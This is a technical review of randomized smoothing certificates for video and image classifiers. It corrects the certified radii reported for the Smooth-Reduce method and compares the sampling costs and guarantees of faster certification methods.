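The text names 128-frame sub-videos with 64-frame clips as the best combination, but the experiments list only clips of 8 and 16 frames. Even if "64" is a misprint for 16, the plots don't support the statement, because they show 128-frame sub-videos only with 8-frame clips. The name of one baseline curve also includes a sub-video length of 128 frames, so it is unclear whether standard smoothing covered the whole video or a single sub-video. The difference matters because an ℓ2 radius over 128 frames is not directly comparable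 with one over 250.

Joshi and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to videos often caused "catastrophic decreases in accuracy", which they suggest may come from a network design that averages predictions over frames. On two example videos, the top class also had lower and more variable scores than in their image experiments. They conjecture that 3D networks are hard to train for noise. Both explanations are plausible. The network averages scores only after processing each noisy clip, so averaging cannot restore detail lost earlier.

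Memory was the other obstacle, and it reportedly often made high-probability certificates impossible. A 64-frame sub-video of 112 × 112 pixels stored as 32-bit numbers takes about 10 megabytes, so 1,000 noisy copies would need about 10 gigabytes, not counting the network's intermediate values. But a program can classify a few copies at a time and keep only the vote counts. Memory then limits how many copies run in parallel but not the total number of votes, which depends on the available time.

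### Separate noise on overlapping frames

The following analysis is derived from the smoothing theorem and is not a published result. Smooth-Reduce extracts the sub-videos first, then adds independent noise to each one. A frame that appears in four sub-videos therefore enters the vote four times, with different noise each time.

All the sub-videos can be treated as one long input, stacked end to end. The network's procedure, including taking the maximum or mean, is then a base classifier on this stack, and each value in the stack has independent noise. The theorem therefore applies, but its radius R bounds the size of the change to the whole stack.

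An attacker changes the original video, however, and every change to a frame appears in all the sub-videos that contain it. If frame t changes by δ_t and appears in m_t sub-videos, the stack changes by a length of

√(m_1‖δ_1‖² + m_2‖δ_2‖² + … + m_T‖δ_T‖²).

This can be as much as √m times the length of the change to the video, where m is the largest number of sub-videos that share a frame. The radius for the original video is therefore

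R/√m.

For example, a 250-frame video holds twelve 64-frame sub-videos that start every 16 frames. Most frames lie in four of them, so m = 4. A computed radius of 0.8 guarantees only 0.4 for the video. An attack confined to the first 16 frames would need a length of at least 0.8, because those frames appear in only one sub-video. The last ten frames lie in none, so changing them cannot affect the result.

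| Sub-video length | A new one starts every | m | Radius for the video if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 frames | 64 frames | 1 | 0.80 |
| 64 frames | 32 frames | 2 | 0.57 |
| 64 frames | 16 frames | 4 | 0.40 |
| 128 frames | 16 frames | 8 | 0.28 |

If the experiments followed the algorithm, the published video radii for Smooth-Reduce are too large by a factor of at least 1.4, because any overlap between sub-videos makes m at least 2. The exact factor depends on how far apart the sub-videos start, which the paper doesn't give. The comparison of sub-video lengths is also affected, because the 128-frame sub-videos need a larger correction than the 64-frame ones if both started at the same intervals.

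A simple case shows that the correction is necessary. Suppose four sub-videos contain the same decisive frame, and the network's score is a linear function of that frame alone. Let the distance from the frame to the decision boundary be 0.3, and let σ = 0.5. Smooth-Mean averages four scores with independent noise, which halves the noise's standard deviation to 0.25. The right class then wins with probability Φ(0.3/0.25) = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885, and the uncorrected formula gives R = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. But a change of just over 0.3 to the frame can move all four scores across the boundary together and change the smoothed classifier's answer, so the true radius is 0.3, exactly what the corrected formula gives.

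Four independent noisy copies of a frame contain as much information about it as one copy with half the noise. This makes the vote more decisive, but the radius should then also be based on the smaller noise. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) give a general theory for certifying classifiers that process noisy inputs in several steps, where later steps may depend on earlier results. They track the combined effect of the steps with a form of differential privacy. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, they report up to 1.6 points more certified accuracy than standard smoothing, a much smaller gain than Joshi and colleagues report for images.

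### Checking the correction on CIFAR-10

The correction can be calculated for the image results because Joshi and colleagues state the number of patches and tabulate certified accuracies. For CIFAR-10 they enlarged each picture from 32 × 32 to 36 × 36 pixels and took 25 patches of 32 × 32, either at random or on a regular grid. A grid with one-pixel steps has five positions in each direction, which gives 25 patches. With this grid, the central 28 × 28 pixels, about 60% of the enlarged picture, lie in all 25 patches, so m = 25 and the correction divides the radius by at least 5.

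The factor of 5 also applies to random patches. Brightening the original picture by one grey level brightens every pixel of every patch by one level. Each patch has as many pixels as the original picture, so the stack of 25 patches changes √25 = 5 times as much as the picture does. The theorem can therefore certify a radius of at most R/5 for the picture.

The table uses the published results at σ = 1.0. Standard smoothing and Smooth-Mean use the same SmoothAdv networks. The last row gives the published Smooth-Mean accuracies at five times the stated radius.

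| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy (%) at radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 50 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| Smooth-Mean, as published | 57 | 55 | 54 | 52 | 49 |
| Smooth-Mean, radii divided by 5 | 57 | 48 | 41 | 28 | 0 |

The correction removes most of the improvement. Smooth-Mean keeps a lead of four to seven points over standard smoothing up to a radius of 0.5, but has no lead at 0.75 and certifies nothing at 1.0, where standard smoothing still certifies 21%. At σ = 0.5, the published accuracy of 58% at a radius of 1.75 becomes 58% at 0.35, where standard smoothing certifies about 57% (interpolated).

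The size of the published gains also suggests that the experiments used separate noise for each patch. At σ = 0.5, Smooth-Mean supposedly certifies 66% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0 without new training. The best SmoothAdv model in Carlini and colleagues' later comparison certified 39.6% at that radius.

A separate problem is that the published average certified radii do not seem to match their definition. Joshi and colleagues define the average with misclassified inputs counted as zero, as usual, and list 2.665 for Smooth-Mean on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0. But the method classified only 57% of the images correctly, and no radius could exceed 3.8 with 100,000 samples, so the average could not be above about 2.2. The listed values look like averages over correctly classified images only, whereas the value for MACER, 0.767, fits an average that includes the zeros. The 3.9-fold improvement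 over MACER that Joshi and colleagues advertise on their project page therefore seems to compare two different quantities.

### Adding the noise before cutting

Joshi and colleagues justify their certificate by noting that the theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that splits the input into pieces and combines their scores. This argument is correct if noise is added to the video once, before it is split. Splitting, scoring and combining then form a single function of one noisy video, so the theorem applies directly and R needs no correction, however much the pieces overlap.

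In the linear example above, all four sub-videos would then contain the same noisy frame. Averaging their scores would not reduce the noise, so the right class would win with probability Φ(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.73, and the formula would give R = 0.3, the true distance. Real networks could still benefit from the overlap, because a network's errors on the same noisy frame may differ with the frame's position in the clip. Measuring this benefit would require a new experiment.

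The paper describes the noise inconsistently. The definition of the smoothed classifier has a single noise term z for all pieces, while the algorithm and the text use independent noise for each. The definition is sound if z is noise added to the full video before cutting. If z is instead one noise array added to every piece after cutting, the theorem does not apply, because subtracting one noisy piece from another cancels all the noise and reveals how the pieces differ.

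Released code could show which procedure produced the results, but the project page links to none. Joshi and colleagues posted the preprint in May 2022, and its listing shows no later revision. They state that they did not study attacks designed for Smooth-Reduce or verify the certificates empirically. An attack with a norm between the corrected and published radii would directly test the published radius.

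The ensemble method behind Smooth-Reduce does not have this problem. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) averages the scores of several networks that all receive the same noisy input. The average is an ordinary base classifier, so its radius needs no correction. When Smooth-Reduce uses separate noise, part of the fall in variance comes from the extra noise samples, and the correction removes that part.

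### Two further claims about Smooth-Reduce

Joshi and colleagues also state a theorem that Smooth-Max never has a smaller radius than standard smoothing. Their proof assumes that the original picture is among the pieces, so the right class's maximum score over all pieces is at least its score on the original. They conclude that p_A cannot fall. This doesn't follow, because a vote goes to the class with the highest score, and taking the maximum can also raise the scores of wrong classes.

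Suppose the network scores the original picture at 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "wolf", and one patch at 0.1 for "dog" and 0.9 for "wolf". Smooth-Max takes the highest score for each class, 0.7 for "dog" and 0.9 for "wolf", so this noisy copy counts as a vote for "wolf". Standard smoothing would have counted it as a vote for "dog". If this happens in most noisy copies, Smooth-Max certifies the wrong class or abstains. Joshi and colleagues say that a bad patch can repeatedly win under the maximum rule and cause more abstentions, so the proof cannot guarantee that Smooth-Max helps on every input. It may still help on average. In their CIFAR-10 tables, Smooth-Max certifies at least as many images as standard smoothing at every radius listed, though without the correction for overlap.

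The other claim is that more pieces make a certificate less likely to be wrong, so fewer noisy copies are enough. The proof treats the k pieces as separate classifiers whose certificates fail independently, each with probability α, and bounds the chance that at least half fail. With α = 0.01 and k = 10, the bound is about four in ten million.

The algorithm combines the pieces into one vote per noisy copy and computes a confidence bound from n such votes, rather than certifying each piece separately. That bound can fail with probability up to α, regardless of the number of pieces. In the comparison where Joshi and colleagues matched the total number of network runs, they used 10,000 votes and α = 0.01 for Smooth-Reduce, against 100,000 votes and α = 0.001 for standard smoothing. The Smooth-Reduce certificates in that comparison are therefore valid with 99% confidence. This makes little difference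 to the radii. In the video experiment, the 1,000 votes give the bound only 1,000 samples, however many pieces each vote combines.

### Certifying the clips separately

Another way to certify a video is to certify each clip separately and take a majority vote over the clips. The calculation below follows from the standard theorem and is not a published method. It requires non-overlapping clips.

Suppose a video has 15 clips, and the smoothed classifier assigns all of them to the same class with a radius of 0.5 each. An attacker has to change the answer on at least eight clips to overturn the majority, and each of those clips needs a change of at least 0.5. The clips have no frames in common, so the total length is at least

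√(8 × 0.5²) ≈ 1.41.

If only ten of the 15 clips have a certificate for the leading class, we can count the other five as votes for a single rival. The attacker then needs to change three clips, and the video's radius is √3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.87. In general, if the attacker must change h clips, the video's radius is the square root of the sum of the squares of the h smallest radii among the clips that voted for the winner.

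Smoothing the whole video with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 0.95, so the clip majority can do better with the same noise. Both methods need about the same number of network runs, because each runs the network on every clip once per noisy copy. With the clip majority, the allowed chance of error adds up over the clips, to 15α in the example.

The classifier must, however, recognise the action in most individual clips under noise. Joshi and colleagues saw accuracy collapse with single clips, and a brief event may occur in only one or two of 15 clips. Non-overlapping sub-videos of 64 frames would be easier to classify, but a 250-frame video contains only three of them. The attacker then has to change two of the three, so the radius grows by a factor of only √2.

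### Streams and sliding windows

*Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window* (Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi, 2023) guarantees a model's average performance over a stream of any length, so it can cover a camera that runs continuously and never produces a finished video. At each step, the model uses only the latest w items and receives a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

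The attacker may change any item, as long as the average ℓ2 length of the changes over the whole stream is at most ε. The attacker can therefore save the budget for an important moment, such as a vehicle's approach to a stop sign. A stronger attacker can change the same item differently in every window that contains it, and the limit then applies to the average over all these changes.

The defence adds Gaussian noise to each item and runs the model once, without a vote. Kumar and colleagues prove that an attack lowers the average expected score by at most

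wψ(ε), with ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

Here ψ(ε) is the total variation distance between the noise around an item and the noise around its changed version. It is the most that a change of length ε can alter the probability of any event. The proof replaces the items in a window with their changed versions one at a time. Each replacement lowers the expected score by at most ψ of the length of that item's change. An item appears in at most w windows, so its change counts at most w times. Because the curve of ψ flattens as the change grows, the sum over the stream is largest when all changes have the same length. The length of the stream then cancels out, which gives wψ(ε). Earlier certificates for reinforcement learning, where a decision can depend on the entire history, weaken as the history grows.

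For small changes, accuracy can fall by at most about 0.4wε/σ. For video frames with a window of w = 16 and σ = 0.5, an average change of ε = 0.01 per frame can lower accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, and an average change of 0.05 can lower it by up to 64. At 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Kumar and colleagues say they have not proved their bound tight, and it can be improved slightly for Gaussian noise. The combined change to a window is never longer than the sum of the changes to its items, so the same argument gives a loss of at most ψ(wε). In the example, this lowers the maximum loss from 64 to 58 points at ε = 0.05, and gives 89 points at ε = 0.1. Longer windows still weaken the guarantee, because an attacker can change every sixteenth frame by 16ε and leave the others unchanged. The average change is then ε, but every window contains a change of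 length 16ε.

The experiments used sound and motion sensors, and the main tests used windows of two items. In the speech task, the model had to recognise spoken digits in a stream that also contained background noise, and each item had 4,000 values. In the human activity task, it distinguished six activities, such as walking and sitting, from accelerometer and gyroscope readings, with 1,500 values per item. Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed models with a method that changed the latest item only when doing so caused an error and the budget allowed it. Accuracy stayed above the certified level in both tasks, and shorter windows gave better certificates.

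A 16-frame video clip has 75 times as many values as the speech windows, so these results don't show how accurate a video model would be under the noise. The method needs far less computation than a voting certificate because each prediction takes one run of the network instead of thousands. But without a vote, the noise causes errors even when nobody attacks. A classifier that returns the right class for 70% of the noisy copies of every clip would be right 70% of the time, while a majority vote over many copies would nearly always be right. The guarantee also covers only the average, so an operator can't use it to tell whether a particular prediction is safe.

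### Video defences since 2022

No later paper appears to have published smoothing-based certified radii for a video classifier. Newer work on video defences has measured accuracy under attack instead. *VideoPure* (2025) uses a video diffusion model to remove an attacker's changes without retraining the classifier, and reports better results than other purification methods against several kinds of attack, including some adapted to the defence. It adds noise by DDIM inversion, which computes the noise from the video itself. The smoothing theorem requires random noise that does not depend on the input, so it would not apply to this design as it stands.

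Plinskiy and colleagues publish no radii either, but they benchmark video networks against a range of attacks, some of which change each value by up to 8 grey levels. Average accuracy under attack ranged from 10.8% for R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, to 40.4% for TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing to the content of neighbouring frames. The network with the highest clean accuracy (86.7%) was only 27.0% accurate under attack, so clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Plinskiy and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how networks combine information across frames, although the networks also differ in size and training data. Nobody has yet tested whether the networks that resist these attacks also have a higher p_A under Gaussian noise.

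## What a certificate costs in samples and computing

The computing needed for a certificate depends on the number of noisy copies and the time and memory each copy takes. The number of copies depends on the top-class probability p_A, the failure probability α and the radius wanted in units of σ. It does not depend on the input dimension d, because the network makes one prediction per copy, however many values the copy contains. The time and memory per copy do grow with d. This is the main reason video takes so much computing, but a network that classifies noisy inputs poorly also needs more copies.

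### How far a unanimous vote can reach

Suppose all n noisy copies get the same label. If the true probability of that label is p, such a vote has a chance of pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which this chance equals α, since any smaller p would make the observed vote less likely than α. Solving pⁿ = α gives a bound of α^(1/n), so the certified radius satisfies

R ≤ σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

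At α = 0.001, this limit is 3.81σ for 100,000 copies and 2.46σ for 1,000. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.00001, it is 2.28σ. A stricter α lowers the limit only slightly when there are many copies. With 100,000 copies, making α a thousand times smaller lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

The formula can be inverted to give the smallest number of copies that could certify a given radius:

n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ).

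| Radius wanted | Lower bound on p_A needed | Unanimous votes needed at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.841 | 40 |
| 2σ | 0.977 | about 300 |
| 3σ | 0.9987 | about 5,100 |
| 4σ | 0.99997 | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | 0.9999997 | about 24 million |

Most of the computing in a standard certificate is therefore used to certify the last part of the radius. Certifying a radius of 2.0 takes 218,000 unanimous votes at σ = 0.5 but only 300 at σ = 1.0. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify a large radius with fewer samples, as long as the network still recognises the video.

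### Close votes

Real votes are rarely unanimous. The table gives the certified radius in units of σ for different vote shares, at α = 0.001.

| Share of votes for the top class | 100 copies | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | no limit |
| 99% | 1.35 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 55% | abstains | 0.002 | 0.087 | 0.113 | 0.126 |

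When the classifier gives 90% of the noisy copies the same label, going from 1,000 to 100,000 copies increases the certified radius by only 14%. When the share is 55%, 1,000 copies are barely enough to avoid abstention, and even unlimited sampling would certify a radius of only 0.126σ.

The second case matters for video because the networks tested so far have been weak under noise. To rule out an even split, the gap between p_A and one half must exceed the sampling error. At α = 0.001, an even chance of success takes about

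n ≈ 2.4/(p_A − 1/2)²

copies, and a 90% chance takes about twice as many. The formula gives about 950 copies for p_A = 0.55, 6,000 for 0.52 and 24,000 for 0.51. The reward for those 24,000 copies is a radius of at most 0.025σ. At σ = 0.5, that covers a change of three grey levels to a single value in the whole video. A larger computing budget cannot make up for a network with a low p_A.

The two-probability formula can help when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. It needs a lower bound on the leader and an upper bound on every rival class, so these bounds must share the allowed chance of error. Suppose a network for 101 classes gives the leader 450 of 1,000 votes and no rival more than 100. With α = 0.001 split equally over 101 bounds, the certified radius is about 0.38σ. With the short formula, the procedure would abstain for any number of copies. On weak video networks, switching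 to the two-probability formula could help more than taking a hundred times as many samples.

### The bill for one video

A video of 192 frames contains 12 clips of 16 frames. If the base classifier f averages the scores of all 12 clips, each vote takes 12 runs of the network, and 100,000 votes take 1.2 million runs. At an assumed speed of 500 clips per second, the 1.2 million runs take 40 minutes for one video.

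| Noisy copies | Clip runs per video | Time per video | Time for 500 videos | Largest possible R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 24 seconds | 3.3 hours | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 4 minutes | 33 hours | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 1.2 million | 40 minutes | 14 days | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12 million | 6.7 hours | 139 days | 4.35σ |

Testing 500 videos at three noise levels, with 100,000 noisy copies of each video, would take six weeks, and adding a denoiser in front of the network would multiply that time.

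Published image timings suggest that 500 clips per second may be optimistic for one older graphics card. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that certifying 500 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 copies each took 962 minutes with a ResNet-50 on an RTX 2080 Ti, or about 870 copies per second. A 16-frame clip has four times as many values as one of these pictures. If the time per value were the same, the card would process about 220 clips per second, and the 192-frame video would take an hour and a half to certify.

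The time per copy grows in proportion to the number of frames if the network processes clips one at a time. It can grow faster in a transformer that relates every patch to every other patch in the video, because doubling the frames quadruples the pairs. Drawing the noise also takes time proportional to d. One noisy copy of the 192-frame video needs 7.2 million random numbers, but generating them is usually much faster than running the network.

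The votes are independent, so eight equal processors could cut 40 minutes to five. Processing many copies together on one machine also saves time, but only until the hardware is fully occupied. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, using a model that answers text prompts about pictures. On four A100 processors, any number of copies up to about 50 took 1.6 seconds, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds, and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Video copies are larger, so they would probably fill the hardware sooner.

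### Choosing the number of copies for each input

The table of vote shares shows that extra copies help some inputs far more than others. Chen and colleagues therefore set the number of copies for each input separately. Before any certification, their method calculates how many copies each possible p_A needs to give a radius within a chosen distance, such as 0.05, of the radius from the full budget. The calculation depends only on σ, α and the full budget, so it takes less than a second and works for any network or dataset.

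For a new input, the method uses 1% of the budget to estimate a rough range for p_A. It then looks up the number of copies for each end of the range and uses the larger number. On 500 ImageNet pictures at σ = 1.0, this cut the average number of copies per picture from 100,000 to about 26,000 and the time from 962 minutes to 250, and lowered no radius by more than 0.05. Giving every picture 26,000 copies took the same time but lowered some radii by as much as 0.35. At σ = 0.5, the method used an average of about 33,000 copies.

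The method gives fewer copies to inputs with a lower p_A, which reduces their certified radius. At σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 42.4%, compared with 43.4% when every picture got the method's average number of copies. The method also stops sampling an input if the full budget would certify a radius of 0.05 or less. A weak video network would produce many such inputs, so the method would save a lot of time but discard many small certificates. A second version limits the loss to the same percentage of every radius. With a 5% limit, it needed about 35,000 copies on average at σ = 0.5.

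The certificate is still meant to hold for each input with confidence 1 − α, but the published algorithm reuses the rough estimate's votes in the final count, which introduces a bias. The bias should be small because the rough estimate uses only 1% of the full budget, and drawing fresh copies for the final count, as Cohen and colleagues do, would remove it.

Someone who only needs to know whether a video is safe at one radius could stop sampling as soon as the votes are sufficient to prove it. At σ = 0.5, 40 unanimous votes are enough for a radius of 0.5. But checking an ordinary confidence bound after every few votes gives the bound repeated chances to be wrong, so the total chance of error exceeds α. A confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds valid at all sample sizes at once, allows any number of checks and keeps the guarantee for each input intact. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues,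 a method of this kind by Voráček cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, and its certified accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of standard smoothing at every radius listed.

### Using far fewer copies

One can also simply use fewer copies for everything and accept smaller radii. The certificate remains valid because the confidence bound allows for the smaller sample. Seferis and colleagues derive a rule for the average loss, which assumes that p_A is above 0.7 for nearly all inputs:

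average radius with n copies / average radius with unlimited copies ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n.

For α = 0.001, z is about 3.29, and the rule gives 98% of the full radius with 100,000 copies, 95% with 10,000, 83% with 1,000 and 46% with 100.

A test of the rule used LLaVA 1.6, the model in the timing experiment above, at σ = 0.5. Each picture came with a harmful request, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. A second language model labelled every answer as harmful or harmless, and these labels served as the votes. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and about 50% of its value with 10,000, slightly better than the rule predicts.

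Seferis and colleagues say that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with minimal loss. By their rule, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 shrinks the average certified radius by about a sixth, which many users might accept. Going down to 100 shrinks it by about half, which is hard to call minimal.

The savings are also smaller when p_A is low. For a single input, the fraction of the radius lost to sampling is approximately

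(z/√n) × √(p_A(1 − p_A)) / (Φ⁻¹(p_A) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. This follows from treating the radius as a straight line over the width of the sampling error. The factor after z/√n replaces the 1.64 of the average rule. It is 1.3 at p_A = 0.9, 2.5 at 0.7, 5 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.55. Seferis and colleagues state that their ratio also applies to individual inputs, but the calculation shows that it varies widely. With 1,000 copies, a video with p_A = 0.6 loses about half its radius.

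### Approximating the vote

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, a method from Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the clean input instead of on noisy copies. It calculates how the network's last internal features would respond to small changes in each input value, and treats that response as linear to get an approximate normal distribution for the class scores under noise. It then converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities, and draws 100,000 samples from it, which takes little computing. It counts how often each class comes first and computes a radius from the counts.

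This takes 10.8 seconds per picture instead of 123.5 on ImageNet, and 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10. The gain is larger on small devices that cannot process many copies at once. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small network took 1.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 691, which is 494 times faster.

However, the confidence bound covers only the random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between this distribution and the network's actual votes. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the last conversion, from normal to Dirichlet, when the scores vary little, but their proof does not bound the error of the linear approximation.

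The published results suggest that this error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified the right class at radius 0 for 8.4% of pictures, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reported 85.4%, also without noise training. With 100,000 copies, counting fails to certify a class at radius 0 only if its true p_A is below one half or extremely close to it. For about 77% of the pictures, the approximation therefore gives the right class a majority that the real votes do not support. Its radii are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, so its higher accuracy should not count as an improvement.

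The method would also be harder to run on video. For a network with 2,048 features, the table of each feature's response to each value in a 16-frame clip has 1.2 billion entries. As 32-bit numbers, these take about 5 gigabytes of memory unless the program processes the table in pieces.

### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

In standard smoothing, the chance of a wrong certificate is at most α for every input. The only randomness is in the noise, so a second certificate with fresh noise gives an independent check. Some faster methods guarantee only that errors are rare on average over inputs. Suppose such a method allows 5% errors, and 50 of 1,000 videos were filmed at night. The method could be wrong about all 50 night videos and still meet its guarantee, and repeating the calculation might give the same wrong answers. Standard smoothing with α = 0.001 would give at most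 one wrong certificate among the 1,000 on average, and the 0.1% limit would apply to each night video as well.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean input. They first classify 10,000 noisy copies of each training picture and record each class's share of the votes. The second network starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they train only its final layer to reproduce these shares. A new picture then needs one network run instead of 10,000.

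The predicted share may be too high, so the method subtracts a fixed correction before computing the radius. It finds the correction by comparing predictions with counted votes on held-out pictures and choosing a value large enough to offset the overestimate on most of them. This step, called conformal calibration, guarantees that across new pictures from the same source, the corrected share exceeds the true p_A no more often than a chosen failure level.

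Park and colleagues tested four small-image datasets: FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from a real vote, for example 70.3% instead of 70.9% on CIFAR-10. But these main results use a failure level of 25% for both methods. When counted votes fail, sampling error has made the bound slightly too high, whereas the second network can be wrong by much more. Park and colleagues acknowledge that stricter levels enlarge the correction and can shrink the radii.

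To match the usual α of 0.001, the calculation would need at least 1,999 held-out videos with counted votes if half of α went to the conformal step. The correction would also have to cover almost the worst prediction among those videos.

The guarantee also assumes that the input has not been attacked. An attacker could target the second network directly and make it return a wrong class with a high predicted share. The smoothed classifier might resist the same attack, but the system no longer runs it. Choosing the class by a vote over a modest number of noisy copies would restore some protection but reduce the speed.

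Training saves computing only if the method is then used many times. Compared with 10,000 noisy runs per picture, the method made up for its training after about 50,000 pictures on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on Tiny ImageNet. Compared with methods that adapt the number of noisy copies, it took 180,000 to 210,000 pictures on CIFAR-10. For 10,000 training videos with 12 clips each, recording the votes alone would take 1.2 billion runs at 10,000 per clip, or 28 days at 500 clips per second. The method could suit a service that continuously certifies videos with one fixed network, but it makes little sense for a single experiment.

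Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, offer an average guarantee that covers attacked inputs. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a quick test. It adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's confidence is above a threshold. To set the threshold, ProxC runs the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled pictures. The test can wrongly approve a prediction changed by an attack only if the original picture has no certificate, so the threshold must be high enough that the test rarely approves pictures without one.

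The calibration pictures are clean, so the method must leave room for an attacker to raise the chance of approval. To keep false approvals below 5% for attacks of length r, the rate on clean pictures must stay below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.41% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration formula counts one extra error as a precaution, so the 0.08% target needs about 1,200 calibration pictures. This would explain why Zargarbashi and colleagues list no result at r = 0.75 for the version that uses one noisy copy of each calibration picture. A version that uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each did reach that radius.

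On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the quick test and a vote to choose the label took 51 runs instead of 2,000. The share of pictures approved, including misclassified ones, fell from 70% to 56% at r = 0.14 and from 55% to 29% at r = 0.5. The measured false approval rates were 2.3% and 0.3%, respectively. Running the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects a picture raises the approved share at r = 0.14 to 72%, but it also raises the average number of runs to 829.

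The 5% limit is an average over inputs, calibration sets and noise, so the error rate can be higher for a rare class or an unlucky calibration set. The limit also holds only if the attacker does not choose which videos arrive. An attacker who does could send mostly videos of a type for which the test is unreliable. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

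The next table applies the image results to the 192-frame video, again at 500 clips per second. It assumes that the video network's votes are distributed like those of the image networks, which is optimistic. The times exclude training and calibration.

| Method | Runs per video | Time per video | Guarantee | Loss reported on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 100,000 | 40 minutes | Each input | – |
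| Chen and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 26,000 | 10 minutes | Each input | At most 0.05 in radius |
| Standard smoothing, fewer copies | 1,000 | 24 seconds | Each input | About a sixth of the average radius |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, with full certificate after a rejection | 829 | 20 seconds | Average | None at r = 0.14 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, quick test only | 51 | 1.2 seconds | Average | 14 points of approved inputs at r = 0.14, 26 at r = 0.5 |
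| Park and colleagues | 1 | 0.02 seconds | Average, unattacked inputs | Under 1 point at radius 0, with a 25% failure level |

For a research experiment on video, 1,000 to 10,000 copies with an ordinary confidence bound seem the sensible choice. This reduces the computing time to between 24 seconds and 4 minutes per video and requires no new assumptions. The UCF-101 experiment used 1,000 copies, which at σ = 0.5 could have certified radii above 1.1, so its low certified accuracy at small radii came mostly from the network's votes rather than the number of copies.

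### Rounding in computer arithmetic

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Voráček and Hein showed in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* that this rounding can make a certificate false. In one of their tests, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 even though an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.8.

When a program adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum to a nearby number that the computer can represent, and the original value affects which results are possible. The last digits of a noisy value can therefore contain information about the clean value, even when the noise is strong. A base classifier designed to read those digits could respond consistently to noisy copies of the original input and differently to noisy copies of a perturbed one. The proof rules out such behaviour only for exact Gaussian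 noise.

An ordinary trained network is unlikely to use the traces that rounding leaves in the digits of a noisy input, but a certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier. Video gives a classifier designed to exploit these traces more values from which to collect them. Adding the noise in 16-bit arithmetic saves memory but rounds more coarsely, since neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about an eighth of a grey level apart.

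Voráček and Hein's fix draws the noisy values from a fixed grid with exactly known probabilities, so the original and the perturbed input can produce the same noisy values. They report that it runs at essentially the same speed as the usual procedure and gives matching certificates for the standard classifiers they tested.

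## Smoothing in fewer dimensions or with uneven noise

Standard smoothing adds equally strong noise to every value of every input. Some newer methods split the input before adding noise, add the noise in a smaller space, give some values more noise than others, or choose a noise level for each input. The mathematics applies to video as well as to images, but there appears to be no published test of any of these methods on video. Joshi and colleagues used the same σ for every frame in their UCF-101 experiment.

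### Splitting the input in two

Xia and colleagues split each image into two sub-images, putting one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block of pixels in the first and the other diagonal in the second. Each sub-image therefore shows the whole scene with half the pixels. The method adds Gaussian noise to both, enlarges them to the original size and classifies each with its own network. It then adds the two networks' vote shares for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

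If the leading class gets a share p₁ from one network and p₂ from the other, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

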